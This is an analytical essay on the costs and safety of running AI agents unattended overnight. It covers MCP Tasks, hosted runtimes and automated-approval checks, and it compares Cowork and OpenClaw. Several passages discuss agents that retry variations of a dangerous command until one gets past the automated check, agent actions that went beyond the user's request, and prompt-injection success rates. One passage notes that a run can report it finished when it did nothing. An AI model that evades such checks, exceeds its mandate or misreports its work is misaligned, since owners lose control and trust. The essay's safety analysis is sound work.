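Some tool calls take longer than a client can reasonably keep a connection open. MCP's Tasks extension lets the server reply at once with a handle, which is an identifier that the client can use to check on the job later. Suppose the invoice agent asks the billing service to prepare yearly statements for 3,000 customers, which takes 20 minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes the procedure:

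1. The client's request declares that it supports Tasks.
2. The server decides that the job will be slow and returns a handle, the status "working", a time limit for the task and a suggested interval between checks.
3. The client sends the handle at that interval to ask for the current status.
4. If the server needs an answer, the status changes to "input_required" and the reply contains the question. The client sends the answer as an update.
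5. When the job ends, the reply contains the result or an error.

If the server's suggested interval between checks is 30 seconds, the client checks about 40 times in 20 minutes. An ordinary program can do this without calling the model. A badly designed host might pass every status report to the model, which would add about 40 requests to the bill.

The handle still works after the client crashes and restarts, as long as the client saved it. An earlier, experimental version of Tasks let a client list its tasks on the server. The maintainers removed this because, without sessions, a server cannot safely tell which tasks to show each client. An agent that loses the handle may therefore start the job again, and 3,000 customers could each receive two statements.

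The client can ask to cancel a task at any time. The server has to acknowledge the request but doesn't have to stop, so an owner who wakes up, notices a mistake and cancels the job can't assume that the remaining statements won't be sent.

Tasks is useful with or without a supervisor. A server could use Tasks to hold a refund until the owner approved it in the morning, if the time limit was long enough. Both the client and the server have to support the extension, and many clients may not.

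### Renting a computer that stays on

In Anthropic's Claude desktop application, a user can restrict a scheduled task to her own computer and choose its permission mode. She can't choose the mode for cloud tasks, but they can run while her computer is off.

Developers who build their own agents can rent a hosted runtime, a service that runs the agent's loop and sandbox on someone else's machines. Anthropic sells one called Claude Managed Agents and has offered scheduled runs on it since at least April 2026. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the usual price of the model's tokens plus $0.08 for each hour that a session is running. An agent that ran continuously for a year would cost about $700 in runtime charges.

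Runtime charges stop while the agent waits for a message or for someone to approve a tool call. Waiting can still cost money, because the cheapest way to store processed input keeps it for only five minutes. Suppose an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 stops at 1 a.m. with 400,000 tokens of conversation, and its owner answers at 7 a.m. The model then has to process the whole conversation again, which costs $2.00. Reading it from storage would have cost 8 cents.

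Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that can wait, as many overnight jobs could. It does not apply this discount to its hosted Managed Agents because their sessions are interactive and have to keep their state from one step to the next.

### When nobody can answer

Automated approval handles most proposed actions, but some still need a person. What happens to these depends on how the developer started the run.

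| Set-up | What happens when an action needs a person |
|---|---|
| Claude Code from a script, default settings | Claude Code refuses the action and the run continues |
| Claude Code from a script, auto mode | After repeated blocks, the action stays blocked and the run continues |
| A developer's program with its own approval function | The run waits for the function to answer |
| The same program with permission prompts turned off | Claude Code refuses the action, tells the model not to try again, and the run continues |
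| Cloud scheduled task, auto mode | After repeated blocks, a prompt appears and the run waits for an answer |

As of March 2026, a headless run ended after repeated blocks. Anthropic described this limit as a backstop against an agent that kept trying to do something its user wouldn't want. Anthropic now lets such runs continue after repeated blocks.

Ending the run leaves the remaining work undone, and waiting may leave the agent idle for the rest of the night. Continuing gives an agent that keeps trying more chances to get a dangerous command past the automated check. In the tester study, the check missed 11% of dangerous commands. If an agent tried ten variations of a dangerous command and the check judged each one independently, the chance that at least one got through would be 69%. The real figure is probably lower, because a check that catches one dangerous command will tend to catch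 similar ones.

A run that continues can also finish with part of the job undone. If the check blocks reminders to five customers, the other 35 still go out, and the owner may assume everyone received one. Claude Code can list refused actions in its final output, so a short script could send that list to her phone.

Missing tools are harder to notice because Claude Code may skip an MCP server whose settings contain an error, continue the run and exit normally. An invoice agent that couldn't reach the billing service might then contact nobody and still report that it had finished. Claude Code lists skipped servers in its messages at the start of a run, but a script has to check for them.

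At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included at least one refusal by auto mode, according to an internal analysis cited by Vorwerck. At the same rate, a nightly job would have at least one refusal on about three nights a month. Gusto's sessions are mostly engineering work with somebody nearby, so an invoice agent could have far fewer refusals.

### A bill for eight hours

Suppose a coding agent works from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. on Managed Agents, using Claude Opus 5.5, and a programmer reviews its work in the morning. The runtime and token prices below are Anthropic's list prices, and all other figures are invented.

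| Item | Assumption | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Connection and access | $240 to write a connector and $80 to set up a credential, spread over 250 runs | $1.28 |
| Sandbox and runtime | 8 hours at $0.08 | $0.64 |
| Model computing | 300 requests, explained below | $30.31 |
| Human review | 30 minutes at $80 an hour | $40.00 |
| Expected loss | 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10,000 accident | $10.00 |
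| **Total** | | **$82.23** |

The cost of running the model depends mainly on how much text the agent resends. The first request contains 20,000 tokens, and each later request adds 2,500, including 500 that the model wrote. The last request contains about 770,000 tokens, which fits in the model's million-token window. Over the night, the model reads 117 million tokens from storage at $0.20 per million, processes and stores 767,500 new tokens at $5 per million, and writes 150,000 at $20 per million.

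Without stored input, the same run would cost about $475 in tokens. Even with it, reading the old conversation accounts for $23 of the $30. If the application regularly shortened the conversation to an average of 100,000 tokens, the reading would cost about $6, plus the cost of writing the summaries. A five-minute cache also expires when requests are too far apart, so a ten-minute test late in the night would mean paying to process the whole conversation again.

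The choice of model affects the total cost less than headline prices suggest. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for new input and output, but the same for reading stored input. The night's tokens would cost $37 with Fable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $15, half as much as Opus, if it needed the same number of requests.

In Anthropic's own example, a one-hour session costs $0.58, or $0.43 with stored input. The example assumes only 50,000 input tokens, so it illustrates how billing works but is a poor guide to the cost of a long loop.

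The next table shows the total for other amounts of review and other accident rates, with the largest item in brackets. An accident still costs $10,000.

| Review time | Accident in 1 of 10,000 runs | In 1 of 1,000 | In 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $40 (model computing) | $49 (model computing) | $139 (expected loss) |
| 30 minutes | $73 (review) | $82 (review) | $172 (expected loss) |
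| 2 hours | $193 (review) | $202 (review) | $292 (review) |

Connection and runtime together cost less than $2 in every case. Over a year of 250 runs, the whole job costs about $20,600, including $320 for connection and access. If somebody else had already written the connector, the programmer would save 96 cents a night.

Someone who runs the agent only once pays the same $320 for a single night, which is 80% of a $401 bill. Connection and access cost more per run than the review until the eighth run. If the connector were written by hand, at the earlier figure of $2,400, each night's bill over the full year would rise by $8.64.

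Shorter reviews probably lead to more accidents. Cutting the review from 30 minutes to five saves $33 a night. At $10,000 an accident, this is worthwhile only if the accident rate rises from one run in 1,000 to less than about four. A morning review can stop bad code from going live, but it can't recall an email the agent sent overnight.

Running the job in the daytime with permission prompts would also cost money. If 100 of the agent's actions needed approval and each took the programmer 30 seconds, she would spend 50 minutes, worth $67, and would probably still review the finished code. Staying to approve the actions would be worthwhile only if the prompts reduced the chance of an accident by more than two-thirds of a percentage point.

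### How many more dangerous attempts

Unattended agents may do more total harm than supervised ones, even if an automated check is more likely than a person to catch each dangerous action, because a person's time no longer limits how much the agents do.

In the tester study, people missed 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands and the check missed 116 of the same commands. Suppose a programmer's agent attempts 100 dangerous commands while she answers the prompts. If she did as badly as the testers, about 86 would get through. With the check in her place, about 11 would. If the agent attempted *r* times as many, about 11*r* would get through, so the check's advantage would disappear when

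r = 910 / 116 ≈ 7.8.

An increase of that size is possible. Kai Zhou at Nuro usually runs three or four sessions at once and also starts agents that work overnight. Suppose a programmer used to supervise one session for eight hours a day and now runs four during those hours and another for seven hours at night. The daily total of agent work rises from eight hours to 39, or 4.9 times as much. If dangerous attempts rose in proportion, accidents would still fall by about 38%.

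Each accident may also do more harm when no one is present. A programmer at her desk may notice a database disappearing and stop the agent after a minute. If nobody looks until morning and the average accident costs twice as much, the break-even point halves to 3.9 and the same programmer's losses rise by about a quarter.

Other tests of auto mode give different miss rates. The last column compares each one with the testers' miss rate of 86.4%.

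| What the check had to catch | Miss rate | Increase in attempts at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 planted commands, also shown to testers | 11% | 7.8 times |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% | 15 times |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic improved the check | 7% | 12 times |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | 5 times |

At the 17% miss rate, the programmer who went from eight hours to 39 would have about as many accidents as before. But only the planted commands allow a direct comparison, because the testers never saw the 52 real actions. Those actions were often ambiguous, and some were included because an employee had refused them.

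This selection overstates how well people perform on the 52 actions. The testers probably did worse on the planted commands than owners would have, because they didn't care about a project that wasn't theirs. A careful owner might miss only 20% of ambiguous actions, and a check that misses 17% would lose its advantage over her if attempts rose by about a sixth.

The miss rate could also be higher than any of these. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, used tasks in which the user's authorisation was deliberately ambiguous and found a miss rate well above 17%, largely because auto mode doesn't review edits to files. Ordinary work contains fewer ambiguous requests than this test, but a vague prompt saved for a nightly run would repeat the same ambiguity every night.

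Prompt injection needs a separate calculation, because an outsider decides how often to try it. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check, so the test is a weak measure of how much protection auto mode's check added.

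The comparison is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same test, 19% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access, and 5.8% succeeded with Auto-review. Codex with Auto-review could therefore face 3.3 times as many attacks before more of them succeeded than without it. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. An attacker who studied a particular company's agent could also succeed more often than either figure indicates.

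### What holds companies back

When an agent runs for eight hours, people's time and the risk of accidents usually cost much more than connecting the agent. Company surveys mostly support this, though they rarely measure these costs directly.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and included 20 detailed case studies. In 68% of cases, the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, far fewer than the 300 requests in the example above. For evaluation, 74% relied mainly on human judgement. The practitioners' biggest difficulty was reliability, including checking whether an agent's answer was correct.

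These answers are about the models of 2025, and agents can now work for much longer. The respondents had also got far enough to build an agent. Companies that gave up because they couldn't connect an old accounting system would be less likely to be included, so the survey may understate how often integration is the obstacle.

McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Large companies can evidently connect agents to at least some of their systems. The share reporting an effect on profit may not have risen because of the cost of reviewing agents' work, but it could equally be because companies chose the wrong tasks or because savings haven't yet reached the accounts.

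The customer examples in Vorwerck's article suggest that the work lies more in controlling agents than in connecting them to other systems. Garner Health connected Claude Code to Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake, but its engineering manager complains about the time his team spent maintaining lists of approved commands. He attributes the company's confidence in its agents to monitoring data and standardised workflows. Gusto sends its MCP traffic through a proxy that inspects prompts and restricts tools. However, Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode and would have had little reason to include one that was struggling to set up connectors.

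No company seems to have published a budget that separates the hours spent connecting agents from the hours spent testing and reviewing them. A company could produce one fairly easily by recording staff time under those two headings for its first ten agents. Without such records, the $320 and $40 in the example are guesses, and the $320 might be far too low for a company with unusual software.

OpenAI's experience suggests that unfinished work is another large cost. The company reported in September 2026 that over half of its successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Suppose 80 of 100 overnight tasks would succeed with people available, and 45 of those would need help. At most 35 could be relied on to finish alone. If every run cost $82.23, each finished task would cost $235. Machine time, tokens and connection would account for $92 of this, and most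 of the rest would pay people to read unfinished work.

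## Whether spending on assistants brings agents sooner

The overnight coding agent costs its owner about $82 a night, of which connection, access and hosting make up less than $2. This gives some reason to doubt that companies bring such agents much closer by building assistants. The argument that they do is short:

1. Assistants and unsupervised agents need the same parts.
2. Developers can reuse an assistant's parts in an agent at little extra cost.
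3. Without assistants, developers would have made those parts later.
4. So spending on assistants brings unsupervised agents sooner.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that a lack of parts was delaying agents. Suppose the connectors for some job would be ready in three years without assistants but are ready today with them. If models need another four years to become reliable enough for the job, agents will start doing it in four years either way. If models need only one more year, agents will start two years sooner with assistants.

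A missing connector is a bigger obstacle to a trial than to a long deployment. On the earlier figures, running the overnight agent once costs $161 if a connector already exists and $2,561 if one has to be written by hand. Over 250 nights, having to write the connector raises the cost from $81 to $91 a night. A job worth $100 a night would still go ahead at the higher cost, but few managers would approve $2,561 for one night's experiment. Assistants may therefore bring agents sooner mostly by making it cheap to find out which jobs agents can do.

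Assistants and unsupervised agents need the same protocols and connectors, and mostly the same sandboxes. Their credential needs overlap only partly, and a permission prompt is useless to an agent when nobody is there to answer it. Agents also need some parts that an assistant can do without, such as a timer, their own identity and a way to reverse mistakes nobody saw.

### Reuse inside one company: Cowork

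Anthropic's Claude Cowork shows how quickly a company can build a new product from parts of an existing one. Programmers had started using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for expenses, receipts and notes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, had for some time called it a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because code and shell commands can do almost anything on a computer. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, a version for people who don't program. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) describes it as having "the very same foundations". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that his team made Cowork in about a week and a half, using Claude Code for most of the work.

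That figure leaves out much earlier work. In Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, a podcast interview, Felix Rieseberg of the Cowork team says Anthropic staff had been making prototypes for at least a year and a half, and Cowork combined the best pieces. He describes it as Claude Code inside a virtual machine with a few more guardrails. The team never considered rewriting Claude Code. Most of what they added for office work is in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every session.

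Users could keep the connectors they had already set up. But according to Anthropic, they have to add their Claude Code skills and plugins again, because Cowork does not read the folder where Claude Code stores them.

At launch, Cowork ran on the user's own computer and asked before it took any significant action. It later gained recurring tasks, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork, a research preview* notes that they ran only while the desktop app was open. In July, about six months after the launch, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* that Claude would keep working after the user closed her laptop, and that scheduled tasks could run with no device online. Since 6 October, all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers, and *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says these users can't switch back.

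The move also reduced access to the user's computer. A session on Anthropic's servers can reach her local files, local connectors and browser only while the desktop app is open. If the small-business owner keeps her ledger in a spreadsheet on her laptop, the nightly invoice job can't read it once she shuts the laptop. The job could still read a ledger kept in an online service.

Cowork is still not fully unsupervised. In Anthropic's July example, Claude prepares for a Monday meeting at 6 a.m. and leaves the follow-up email as a draft. When it needs a decision, it sends the question to the user's phone. Anthropic promised at the time that "nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it". In October, however, it announced that automated approval would become the default in most of its apps, so whether users must approve work first may now depend on their settings.

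Cowork is strong evidence that reuse can be cheap, but only for a company that already owns the model, the loop and the prototypes. It also makes "spending on assistants" harder to define. Rieseberg says the team wants people who are used to asking questions to step back gradually as Claude takes on bigger tasks for longer, so part of Cowork's budget was meant to produce more independent agents from the start.

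### Reuse by an outsider: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people contact through WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services. Peter Steinberger owned none of the large parts of the first prototype, which he built in an hour, according to the host in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* (2026).

OpenClaw's *Pi integration architecture* describes how OpenClaw embedded an existing open-source coding agent, called pi, in its own messaging software. According to OpenClaw, pi's packages supplied the agent loop, the code that runs tools, the links to different model companies and the storage for sign-in details. OpenClaw's developers added tools for messaging and sandboxing, and a way to switch to another account when one fails.

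Making the prototype usable by many people took far more than an hour. Willison (2026) reports 10,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 600 contributors in less than three months. Steinberger told Fortune (2026) that he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. He announced in February that he was joining OpenAI.

Pi saved the developers time at the start, when they most needed to get something working, but they later replaced most of what they had borrowed. OpenClaw now has its own built-in loop, and its documentation says OpenClaw contains no outside agent framework, although it still uses one pi package to draw its text interface.

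OpenClaw can also act without a message from its owner. It has a scheduler for jobs at exact times and a "heartbeat", which OpenClaw recommends for checking an inbox or a calendar. By default, the heartbeat wakes the agent about every 30 minutes and gives it the full context of the main session. With a 50,000-token context, 48 heartbeats a day use 2.4 million tokens. At $5 per million, the earlier price for processing new input with Claude Opus 5.5, that is $12 a day, or about $4,400 a year, before the agent has done any work. Stored input would not help much, since the cheapest kind expires after five minutes. The software is free, but to cut this bill, an owner has to shorten the context, wake the agent less often, or run a model on her own machine.

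The ability to act came with only some safeguards. The scheduler records each task, but the heartbeat never does. OpenClaw warns owners to treat incoming messages as untrusted, and by default a stranger who writes to the agent needs approval first. But in the main session, according to OpenClaw, the agent's tools can run commands directly on the owner's computer unless she sets up a sandbox.

OpenClaw therefore supports the claim that reuse costs little, at least at first, but gives less support to the claim that large companies had to build assistants first. An independent open-source project supplied the coding agent, and the messaging services had existed long before. However, OpenClaw could not have built a capable model from volunteers' work.

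### What developers would have used instead

If no company had built assistants, developers who wanted agents would still have had other ways to connect a model to the world.

| Substitute | What it replaces | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Web APIs older than language models | Most of the work behind a connector | Tool descriptions, approval, checking the results |
| Agents that operate a screen | The connector, even for a service with no API | Narrow permissions, containment, approval |
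| Coding agents that write connectors | A programmer's time | Credentials, upkeep, approval |

Most official MCP servers are thin wrappers around web APIs, and services were using OAuth for programs with no user present a decade before ChatGPT. Without MCP, developers would have written more adapters and repeated each other's work. That would probably have cost more and perhaps delayed agents by some months, though nobody has measured the delay.

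An agent that operates a screen looks at an image of it and decides where to click or type, so it can in principle use any service that a person can. Anthropic treats this method as a fallback. Cowork uses a browser for sites without APIs, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, it takes over the user's screen "only when it has to".

Cost is one reason to prefer a connector. The earlier ten-request job used 95,000 input tokens. The same job might take 40 requests on a screen, because each request covers one click or a line of typing. If each request adds 1,500 tokens for a new image and the model's reply, the total is 1.37 million tokens, about 14 times as many. Keeping only the latest three images would cut this to 371,000, still nearly four times the original.

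Working through a screen also gives an agent more chances to make errors than using connectors. If each of ten connector calls has a 1.7% chance of failing, the lowest error rate among PostHog's busiest clients, 84% of runs have no failures. To match that, a run of forty screen actions would need each action to succeed 99.6% of the time. If each succeeded 99% of the time, only 67% of runs would be free of errors. These figures overstate how many jobs would fail, because a model can see many of its mistakes on the screen and correct them, but every correction adds more requests.

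Websites may also refuse to serve the agent. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues that the web was made for human visitors and often resists agents. One obstacle is CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask visitors to prove they are human. Another is Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of internet traffic and in July 2025 began blocking AI crawlers unless a site permits them. A crawler that copies thousands of pages is different from an agent that works in its user's browser, but a website can't always distinguish them, and the site's owner may not want either.

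The most serious drawback of letting an agent work in its owner's signed-in browser is that it can do anything there that she can, whereas a connector with a narrow credential might let it read only invoices. Rieseberg says the only really safe way to let a model operate a person's own computer is probably to have her approve each action, at which point she may as well do the work herself. Without connectors, some owners would have waited to use agents, and others would have given agents their browsers. For the second group, connectors make agents safer but don't necessarily bring them sooner.

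Coding agents now write many connectors, but they don't count as an independent substitute, because they are themselves a product of spending on assistants.

None of these substitutes replaces a reliable model or a good automated check, and assistants have probably contributed a lot to both. Because many people used Claude Code under supervision, Anthropic had more examples of actions that go too far when it developed auto mode. Customers who pay for assistants also help pay to train the next models. If spending on assistants brings agents forward by years instead of months, it most likely does so by improving models and checks, which would have been possible even if Anthropic had never published a protocol.

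### Whether tools turn into agents

People were arguing about the difference between assistants and agents well before language models could do either job. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which was worried about AI, for neglecting what he called tool AI. A tool works out which action would best achieve an aim and shows it to the user, instead of carrying it out as an agent would. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user. He thought very capable AI could take the same form, so that people could examine a plan before anyone acted on it.

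The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. First, having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, so a company that drops this step will outcompete one that doesn't. Second, a system that can choose its own actions can also choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and how long to think, and this should make it better even at answering questions.

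The history of coding assistants supports the economic argument quite well. Claude Code's users switched off approval prompts as they gained experience, and Anthropic eventually made automated approval the default. Neither change required redesigning the model. In the loop that connects a model to its tools, the difference between Karnofsky's tool and his agent is whether the application waits for a person's approval before it runs the model's call.

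But people still require approval for some actions. Garner Health's engineering manager won't let Claude send emails on his behalf, and Stripe makes users confirm refunds. This is what we would expect if owners weigh the effort of checking against the harm a mistake could do. It is also consistent with Branwen's argument, which implies that the remaining checks will disappear as models make fewer mistakes. These products don't test his claim about learning, which is more about how developers train models than how customers use them.

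Some researchers still think that tools are the better goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without having goals of its own. One proposed use is as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that another system's action will cause harm and block the action if the chance is too high. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre argues that developers should make powerful tools instead of systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

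Neither proposal needs many of the parts in the shared layer. A tool that answers questions may need connectors and credentials to read data, but it doesn't need a connector that can send money. A funder who agrees with Aguirre could therefore support tools that read data without paying for tools that take actions. She couldn't stop others from adding those actions, though, because an owner can get a missing action from somebody else's server, as the Gmail example showed.

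If Bengio's guardrail worked well, it would make supervision less necessary, and more companies would let agents run alone. Its supporters may accept this drawback because the guardrail would also make each of those agents safer.

### If agents are coming anyway

If spending on assistants does not affect when agents arrive, extra connectors only save money, while each safeguard prevents some harm. This is the simplest case for building safeguards early, and it is stronger if early choices are hard to change. For instance, safer templates for MCP servers in 2024 would have cost very little.

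Chan and colleagues add that poor reliability, weak oversight and a lack of recourse may keep careful companies from using agents, but may not stop motivated criminals. Without safeguards, a larger share of the agents in use could therefore belong to people who don't care about the risks.

The first of two good objections is that developers who start too soon may choose the wrong design. For example, when MCP's maintainers removed sessions, companies that had built on them had to redo the work. A safeguard made for today's agents could become outdated in the same way.

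Safeguards can also increase use. Chan and colleagues give the example of HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. It made people willing to pay online and so helped electronic commerce grow. Undo buttons and agent identities could do the same for agents. If a safeguard halves the expected loss from each run but causes people to start three times as many runs, total losses rise by half. The agents may still be worth having, because the benefits also triple, but someone who cares mainly about the total number of accidents would consider this a worse outcome.

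### Which investments cut cost and which cut risk

A funder might try to avoid this problem by funding only investments that make agents safer, not those that make them cheaper. The table applies this distinction to the overnight coding agent, which costs $82.23 a night, including $10 of expected loss. The sizes of the improvements are invented.

| Investment | Assumed improvement | Saving per night | Mainly cuts |
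|---|---|---|---|
| More connectors | A free one replaces one that costs $240 | $0.96 | Cost |
| Cheaper hosting | The hosted runtime becomes free | $0.64 | Cost |
| Narrow credentials | The average accident does half as much damage | $5.00 | Risk |
| Logs that raise an alarm | Somebody stops accidents sooner, which saves a fifth of the damage | $2.00 | Risk |
| Undo | The owner can fully reverse half of all accidents | $5.00 | Risk |
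| Safeguards good enough to shorten the review | Five minutes of reading replace 30, with no more accidents | $33.33 | Both |

A narrow credential and an undo button together save less than the sum of what each would save alone, because the narrow credential leaves less damage to undo. Some investments both save people time and limit damage. Automated approval saves some of a reviewer's time and catches commands that she would have missed. Machine identities spare the owner from signing in again and expire before a thief can make much use of them.

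On these assumptions, each safeguard cuts the cost of running the agent by more than free connectors and free hosting would together. Review is the largest cost of the night, followed by model computing and then accidents, so reducing the cost of review or accidents brings unsupervised agents closer. A funder probably can't fund safer agents without also funding more of them. She can still prefer safeguards to free connectors, because only safeguards reduce the harm from each run. Total harm will fall only if harm per run falls faster than the number of runs grows.

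The answer depends partly on whether an owner uses a safeguard in addition to her review or instead of it. In the last row, the expected loss stays at $10 a night, and the only benefit is saved time. If the cheaper agent then runs on twice as many nights, total expected losses double. If the owner had kept her 30-minute review and added the undo button, her expected loss would have fallen to $5 a night.

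A charitable funder has little reason to pay for connectors, since companies that want customers will write them anyway. She could do more by funding work that has no obvious buyer. For example, she could pay someone $80 an hour to review changed descriptions in the official MCP registry for just over three hours a day, which would cost about $95,000 a year. She could also fund an independent trial of automated approval, or pay to have undo and dry runs added to a few widely used open-source servers.

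A government has more influence over services than over agents. It would struggle to keep connectors from the public, because the web APIs already exist and a coding agent can write the rest. Trying to do so might also push owners towards agents that operate a browser, which are harder to limit and monitor. Bandara and colleagues suggest that agents label each web request with their own identity and that of the person they represent. Honest developers might do this, but a criminal would omit the label or copy someone else's. Rules for services would still apply to the criminal's agent, because a payment company can enforce a spending limit on an account without knowing what kind of software is making the payment.

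Governments also buy software in large quantities. An agency could buy only agents that have their own identity, narrow credentials and a log they can't alter, much as NIST's principles recommend. This would matter most for agent identity, which a small funder can't establish alone because an identity is of little use until many services recognise it.
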